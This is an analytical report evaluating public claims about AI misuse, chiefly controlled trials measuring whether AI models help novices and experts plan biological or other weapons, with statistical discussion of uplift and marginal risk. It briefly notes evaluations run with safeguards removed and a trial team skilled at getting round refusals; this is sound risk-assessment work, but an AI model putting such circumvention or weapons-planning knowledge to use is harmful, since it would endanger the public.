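# How accurate are public claims about AI misuse, compared with the evidence?

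## What a claim about AI misuse says, and how it can be checked

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Someone might ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, break into a company's network with code a model wrote, or make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The term excludes accidents and damage an AI system does that nobody intended. Journalists, politicians, companies and researchers make strong public claims about how much misuse AI already allows, and governments write rules with those claims in mind.

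Public claims about AI misuse have both overstated AI's role in attacks and underestimated how soon it would gain relevant abilities. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI "drives 80%" of attacks with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but they counted every attack by any group they believed to use AI, whatever part AI played in the attack. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of biology experts and experienced forecasters, the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the results came out.

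### Four kinds of claim

The claim "AI helps criminals hack" could mean that a model can write working attack code (capability), that criminals with the model get into systems they couldn't have broken into without it (uplift), that criminals are using the model (use), or that there are more break-ins than there would have been without it (harm). Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

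| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can answer or do something | Benchmarks, red-teaming, laboratory demonstrations |
| Uplift | A person with the model can do what they otherwise could not | Controlled trials with human participants |
| Use | People are doing it | Incident reports, and companies' accounts of attacks and abuse they have observed |
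| Harm | Harm has increased because of it | Statistics over time, with some way to rule out other causes |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave. Both provide good evidence of capability but leave out most of what an uplift claim needs. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that multiple-choice benchmarks often ignore how a system interacts with its users, and that red-teaming usually lacks the controlled comparison needed to estimate an effect on people.

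There can be a wide gap between what a model does in a test and what an attacker could do with its help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But it describes the effect on real risk as substantially uncertain, because an attacker would also have to obtain equipment and restricted materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

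In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured both capability and uplift. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training to draft attack plans for invented chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used ordinary internet search, some used a pre-release model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI then scored them. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones. Yet only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's standard for uplift, a difference that the instruction ratings alone would not have shown. The standard was strict and the chemical plans showed some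 operational gains, so chemical uplift is better described as unconfirmed than as absent.

Nobody carried out any of these plans, of course, so even the radiological result concerns planning and not the making of a weapon.

A trial can demonstrate uplift by showing that volunteers get further with a model, but it cannot show that anyone with a motive to do harm has tried to use one. Use does not prove uplift either, because a fraudster who writes emails with a chatbot may have written them just as well before. Showing that use has led to harm is also very hard in practice. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal and state-backed groups use AI in cyber operations, but could not tell whether AI had raised the overall scale and severity of attacks. Recorded attacks might rise because of AI, or because defenders have become better at noticing them.

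The inference also fails in the other direction. If no one has yet caused a disaster with a model, that is weak evidence about what the model can do, especially if the model is new.

### Measuring uplift

From here on, "uplift" means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for bad actors' gains on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. That last sense compares models rather than people's performance, so to understand "uplift" in a company's report, a reader needs to know what the company compared.

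The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting benchmark tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, offers only provisional advice on trials with people. It warns that participants in the no-AI group may meet AI-written material through their search engine or consult a chatbot at home. Either would tend to make the AI look less useful than it is.

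Even when a trial gives a clear result, uplift can be expressed as a ratio or a difference, and the two can leave very different impressions. If *p₀* is the share of people who succeed without AI and *p₁* is the share who succeed with it, the ratio is *p₁ / p₀* and the difference is *p₁ − p₀*.

Suppose that of every 100,000 people who attempt some harmful project, 1 succeeds without AI and 10 succeed with it. The ratio is 10, so a headline saying AI makes success "ten times more likely" would be accurate. The difference is 9 in 100,000, or 0.009 percentage points, and 99,990 of every 100,000 people with AI would still fail.

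Whether this matters depends on *N*, the number of people who try:

extra successes = *N* × (*p₁ − p₀*)

If 100 people try, the expected number of extra successes is 0.009, or about one for every 111 groups of that size. If a million people try, it is 90, because there would be 100 successes instead of ten. The expected extra harm is this number multiplied by the damage each success does. A scam that costs each victim fifty dollars does little total damage without a great many attempts. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a hundredth of an expected success may be worth worrying about. AI could also increase *N*, the number of people who try, by making the project look easier. If three times as many people try, expected successes rise thirtyfold instead of tenfold.

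So real-world harm does not rise in proportion to uplift on a task. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The invented example also shows why a null result needs care. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at 0.5% for novel claims about AI. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated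 studies.

If researchers tested the invented project on 500 people, half of them with AI, almost certainly nobody in either group would succeed. The researchers would correctly report no significant difference, even though the true success rate is ten times as high with AI. Zero successes among 250 people would rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1.2%, which is about 120 times the rate assumed for people with AI. This is one reason to test easier steps on the way to the harmful act. Legal and ethical limits are another, and researchers often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills.

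Most real trials are not large. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about their uplift studies and found sample sizes from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. "The study found no significant uplift" can therefore mean that the confidence interval is narrow and close to zero, or that it is wide enough to include a large effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally advises that reports state what a small study lacks the power to show. In very large trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. To guard against this, Gupta and colleagues required the gain to be both statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale.

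*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than test hypotheses, because no regulator is currently waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. This seems right for designers who want to know where a model helps and where it hinders, but it is less useful for checking public claims. The claim that AI makes novices more dangerous is a comparison, so even a detailed description of novices using AI cannot settle it without a group to compare them with.

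### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns people at a task. Marginal risk is the wider notion: the risk that AI adds to what existing tools already make possible, once defences are taken into account. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the idea its most worked-out form. Their subject was open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter, but the procedure works for AI in general. It has six steps:

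1. Name the threat: who would do what, by what means and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without the model.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to fake intimate images. People had long made such images with Photoshop (step 2), and online platforms had some means of taking them down (step 3). Open models made it possible for someone without skill to produce sexual images of a particular individual, and there were already real victims (step 4). The models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so there is little hope of withdrawing them (step 5). They judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

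They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools on their own code, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had done this successfully with open models. Step 6 matters a lot here, because the judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not sharply change the balance between attack and defence.

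They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it does not by itself show an increase in risk.

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose, so its size depends on the baseline. If a company compares each new model with the previous one, each increase may look small even as the total increase over the internet of 2022 grows large. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about marginal risk, and a claim that it is "low" is hard to assess unless its author states the baseline.

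### How to score a claim

The following chapters compare each claim first with the evidence available when it was made, then with what researchers learned later. A claim is an overclaim if it was stronger than the evidence supported at the time, and an underclaim if it was weaker. Later evidence can show whether a claim turned out to be true, but it can't change how well founded the claim was when it was made. For example, by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described AI systems as particularly good at finding software flaws, which could benefit both attackers and defenders. That is a reason to redo the 2024 analysis of software flaws, but not to rate the original judgement lower.

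Scoring a claim also requires knowing which model was tested and the state of its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful requests. Some researchers switch these off to learn what the model could do if someone got around them, so their results do not describe what an ordinary user gets. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon added safeguards after finding radiological uplift in the pre-release model, and that in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds. These results supported the claim "Amazon's model helps people plan radiological attacks" for the first version tested, but not for the version with added safeguards.

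Uplift claims can be checked against a sentence template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The template has slots for the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period studied. If someone cannot fill the slots, the claim probably goes beyond what the study behind it supports.

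Even specialists confuse claims about the present with claims about the future. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" with how well they would do with the same model a few years on, once they had learned to use it better. New models widen the gap between present and future results. Bengio and colleagues recount that early trials of AI help with biological threats found little or no effect, while a later one, with newer models and without the relevant safeguards, found substantial help on stand-in tasks. A commentator who said at the time of the early trials that chatbots had put biological weapons within a novice's reach was overclaiming, even if some later model were to make the statement true. Citing those trials today as proof that AI gives no help is underclaiming, although their figures were accurate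 for the models tested.

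## Controlled studies of biological planning and knowledge

The first trials of whether AI helps people with biological weapons followed a public argument that began in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some people warned that chatbots would soon make such weapons accessible to amateurs. Others replied that an attacker could find the same information with a search engine. Neither side had yet published a comparison of people who used a chatbot with people who did not.

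### The claims of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The groups reported that the chatbots named candidate viruses and outlined ways to obtain them. From this the paper concluded that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

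Every group had chatbots, so the exercise could not show how far the same people would have got with only a search engine. Participants could also search the web on their own devices during the hour, so it is hard to say how much of what they found came from the chatbots. The paper discloses most of these limitations. Its methods section describes the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and its discussion states that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. The chatbots also failed to mention a serious obstacle to one of their suggestions. The exercise did show that the chatbots were capable and that their safeguards were weak, as one of the three groups met no refusals.

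A month later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate that the company had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing pieces unless suitable guardrails were in place. He gave only a coarse public summary of the study and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check the findings he extrapolated from.

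The condition about guardrails in Amodei's written testimony is missing from his words at the hearing, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. It is also missing from Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, which reports a stronger claim than the testimony made: Amodei feared that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years".

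There was also little evidence for the opposite claim, that chatbots add nothing beyond what a search engine provides. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called it an open question whether the models of the time taught dual-use topics (those useful for both legitimate research and harm) better than search engines did. Sandbrink suggested that they might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points that the user did not know to ask about.

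### The first trials

A RAND trial in early 2024 gave the sceptics some support. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) set up 15 teams, or "cells", to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 three-person cells across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

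Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

With this formula, a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other scores lower than it would with an ordinary average. One cell with a chatbot scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave a viability of 2.37 rather than the average of 2.88.

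Cells with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for cells without one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time. No plan, with or without AI, scored in the range labelled satisfactory.

The RAND trial was very small, with only twelve cells. Its published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. The upper end is a tenth of the scale, the smallest gain that Gupta and colleagues later counted as material in their Amazon study. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit for people like its participants using the chatbots of summer 2023, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

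The trial provides much less evidence about what the models knew. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google, which a member of one cell said "just saves time". The other chatbot answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers and felt that this slowed them down. Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of such models as assistants. The trial cannot establish that, because one chatbot often declined to help. They also came close to the sceptics' claim by writing that the chatbots' troubling answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet".

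A cell's make-up seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two extra cells whose members knew little about biology or chatbots came last and third from last among all 15, despite having AI. Another extra cell, whose members were skilled at getting round safeguards, came first, with a score of 5.24. But its members got the biology in their plan mainly from carefully reading published papers, and its score did not go through the formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

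OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students within days of RAND's. The AI groups used GPT-4 as well as the internet, and OpenAI supplied a research version with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains passed the significance threshold that OpenAI had set. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes the effect on accuracy as mild at most.

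Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected that OpenAI's threshold for statistical significance, which it had corrected for multiple comparisons, was too strict and hid a worrying result. Researchers who make many comparisons are more likely to find a "significant" difference by luck. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten would need a p-value below 0.005.

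The objection has some merit, because a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the outcomes are related, as accuracy and completeness surely are, and all four differences favoured the people with GPT-4. But dropping a correction because the result looks interesting defeats its purpose. Even if the gain was real, it was small, at less than one point out of ten.

In March 2024, Walsh warned that neither study should count as conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better research.

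### Later models and larger gains

The models' own knowledge of biology had improved considerably by 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures the ability to identify or fix problems in virology experiments, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question typically has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%.

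Models that anyone can download now reach this level too. Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models, compared 13 such models in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), using the text-only questions from a newer version of the test. Experts had scored 21.1% on those questions. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the best of the 13 scored 56.4%. These scores don't measure what a person can do with a model's help.

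To test Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, Anthropic asked novices to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and participants with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

A ratio of 2.53 implies that the internet group averaged less than 40% of full marks, because otherwise the Opus 4 group's average would have exceeded the maximum. The ratio does not show whether the Opus 4 group's plans were good or only less bad than the internet group's.

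Anthropic went on to test people with doctorates in biology. With Claude Opus 4.5, they scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only group on a task about reconstructing a virus. With Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, experts earned about 64% of the available marks, compared with about 37% without it. That is a large gain of 27 percentage points, though the ratio is only 1.7. The falling ratios don't show that newer models help less, because the tasks differed and experts start from a higher score than novices, which leaves less room to multiply it.

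The best-known figure comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked on the question-and-answer tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding or long design task, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their ordinary safeguards on.

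According to the paper's abstract, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds are the share of answers that are correct divided by the share that are incorrect. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the two accuracy rates. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, which made it roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, and the interval excludes an effect close to zero.

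Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they got 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so some of that lead may come from the extra time. Novices without AI had the same time limit as novices with it, and got 5.1%. Someone who marked the statements at random would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement one 0.1% of the time, so the novices without AI may have done little better than guessing.

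Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. About 80% of participants asked the AI for direct answers at some point, so part of the measured uplift comes from people passing on a model's answers, sometimes after making them worse. A correct answer is useful to a would-be attacker even if they don't understand it, but someone who can't judge an answer won't notice when it is wrong.

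The only benchmark on which AI gave no advantage was a long virology design task. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the help AI could have given, which was finding the right source. This explanation is still a guess, because only about 15 people did the task and a mistake in the instructions affected part of the scoring.

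Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safeguards than their data support. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them, and infer that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The percentage comes from an AI system that labelled participants' written comments. That system also found chatbot refusals in the comments of 22% of participants in the condition without AI, although they had no chatbot. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts.

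### Plans that still fail

Results have been weaker when novices had to produce a complete biological attack plan. In the Amazon study, 139 of the 527 participants worked on a biological scenario, and Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift among them. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological plans, the lowest share of the four weapon types. Even for plans written or revised with the model, the less optimistic of the two expert panels put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 7% and of mass casualties at 2.6%.

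Reflection ran a much smaller trial with a pre-launch version of Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert scored each plan against 14 criteria. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

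Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift in the sense used here. It compared one model with another, which bears on the company's narrower question of whether Beam adds risk when Kimi K3 is already available. The zeros suggest that the typical novice made no progress in five hours. The person who scored 56 is harder to dismiss, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and for a weapon of this kind the rare capable user matters more than the median one.

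### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Model | Task | Result with AI, against without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 cells of three | Two chatbots of 2023, safeguards on | Attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 on a scale of 1 to 9 |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4, weaker safeguards | Written answers on biological threats | Accuracy up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10 |
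| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices | Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a weapon | 2.53 times the score |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Claude Mythos Preview | Written biological plans | About 0.64 against 0.37 of full marks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models of 2025, safeguards on | Test questions, coding and design | About 17% against 5% correct |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 novices | Amazon model before release | Attack plan | No material uplift |

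The time allowed does not explain the pattern. RAND's participants had far more time than any others, up to 80 hours each, and AI gave them no measurable benefit. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the scores of novices without AI hardly changed as the hours passed, so they did not catch up with those who had it.

Safeguards explain part of the difference in results. Refusals clearly held back some of the RAND cells. But OpenAI found only small gains even after weakening the safeguards, while Zhang and colleagues found large gains with them on. Participants in the Zhang study mostly had scientific questions to answer, which give a model less reason to refuse than a request for help with an attack.

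Better models are probably the main cause. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of two models on the same task, where the stronger one gave the larger gain, although such uplift trials have sometimes had only eight to ten participants. The type of task also seems to matter. A model can often answer a test question outright, but a plan depends on many decisions, and experts may give the whole plan a low score for one fatal mistake. This could be why the Amazon study still found no material uplift in biology, despite using a much newer model than RAND's. Its standard was also stricter, since it required a gain both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

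Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift figures across such different studies, and "4.16 times" and "2.53 times" certainly should not be compared directly. Repeating RAND's trial with a 2026 model and the original scoring would do more to separate these causes than running another trial with a new design.

### A plan is not a weapon

Experts do not yet expect the higher-scoring plans to work. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that even the best plan from one of its trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A year later, experts working with Mythos Preview did not produce a fully viable plan either.

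A plan can improve a lot and still be likely to fail. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice has an 80% chance at each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If help raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%, more than three times as high. If the help improves nine steps but leaves one impossible, the overall chance stays at zero.

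Participants in the written trials also did not have to obtain materials, keep equipment working or notice that a culture had died. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on the difficulty of learning laboratory work as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn demanding laboratory work for a terrorist attack. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because making an explosive differs from making a virus, and because a case chosen for its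 success gives little indication of how often others have failed.

A lack of knowledge has also stopped attackers. According to Mouton and colleagues, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts to use a biological toxin because it did not understand the bacterium it was working with. A good chatbot might correct that kind of error. Testing whether it can also replace hands-on laboratory practice requires trials like the one with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), because written tests cannot measure this.

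### How the 2023 claims held up

Soice and colleagues overclaimed when they said that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Their evidence was an hour of questions to chatbots, with no control group. It supported their claim that chatbots would discuss dangerous biology with non-scientists, and it made their call for outside testing before release reasonable. Later trials give more support to their view on knowledge, but still do not show untrained people producing a workable plan.

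Amodei's written forecast fares better, partly because he worded it carefully. By July 2026, when the period he named ended, models had overtaken virologists on troubleshooting questions, and his own company's trials had found large gains for both novices and experts. He was therefore right about the direction and roughly right about the speed. It remains unproven that AI could fill in *all* the missing pieces, since even the best plans contained errors. But he had described a substantial risk without guardrails, and companies did add guardrails, so the lack of an attack doesn't refute his forecast. It was a reasonable extrapolation from evidence that the public could not inspect. The press version went further, giving a two-year deadline and not mentioning guardrails.

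The claim that chatbots add nothing to a search engine was too strong even in early 2024. RAND's trial showed only that 2023 chatbots, with their safeguards on, did not measurably improve the plans of a dozen small teams. The broader claim has since become false for biological knowledge, because novices with AI can answer questions that they cannot answer with the internet alone. The evidence on complete attack plans still conflicts, since AI produced clear gains in Anthropic's trials but no material ones in Amazon's. Citing the RAND result today as proof that chatbots are no better than Google therefore understates what the evidence shows.

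## Trials in a real laboratory

The largest public test of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Both groups could use the internet.

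### How the trial worked

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. A warm-up task tested whether they could measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The last task was to measure an amount of genetic material. The researchers kept the tasks separate and chose materials that would not combine to make anything dangerous.

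*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, describes the participants as mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. They were given a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. To prevent participants from getting help from other people, the researchers blocked email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post.

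Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before assessment. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial started and fixed their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. These precautions are reassuring because part of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Forum also had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the design.

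### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned to test only whether the AI group did better (a one-sided test). This gave P = 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
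|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on keeping cells alive (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But attendance came after random assignment, so this comparison is less trustworthy than the main one. The timing data are better evidence that AI helped. People with AI succeeded with the cells about six days sooner on average, and they typically needed three attempts rather than four. The paper concludes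 that AI "did improve cell culture performance". I would say only that it probably did, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model treats the tasks as related but not identical and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. Quoting "1.4 times" without the interval omits that the data are also compatible with a reduction of about a quarter.

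There were more signs that AI helped people make partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed 21 of them. Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps, but the pattern is the same, and the only exception is the last step of DNA assembly. The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to every later step. An analysis that accounted for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

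### What the trial could and could not detect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, a difference that large would have given the trial 90% power. The actual success rates were far lower, so the trial had much less power than planned.

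For two groups of *n* people, the smallest gap that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

*p₁ − p₀* ≈ 2.8 × √( [ *p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) ] / *n* )

The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power. With *n* = 76 and *p₀* = 6.6%, the equation gives a *p₁* of about 22%, so AI would have had to more than triple the completion rate for the trial to reliably detect the difference. According to the paper's own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of a significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, which would mean about 12% of the AI group finishing.

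The confidence interval, not the power calculated beforehand, determines which effects this trial ruled out. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, or from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The result is therefore good evidence against the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for and against a tripling, but it does not rule out a doubling or a halving. Zhang and colleagues found a 4.16-fold gain in the odds of a correct answer on computer tasks, which is well above this range. This suggests that such gains do not carry over fully to laboratory work, although the tasks and participants were different.

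The comparison also rests on only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, only one or two people in each group would have completed all three, instead of four and five. The main result therefore depends a good deal on how many unusually able people happened to be in each group.

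### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a job of about three days. Five people had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1.

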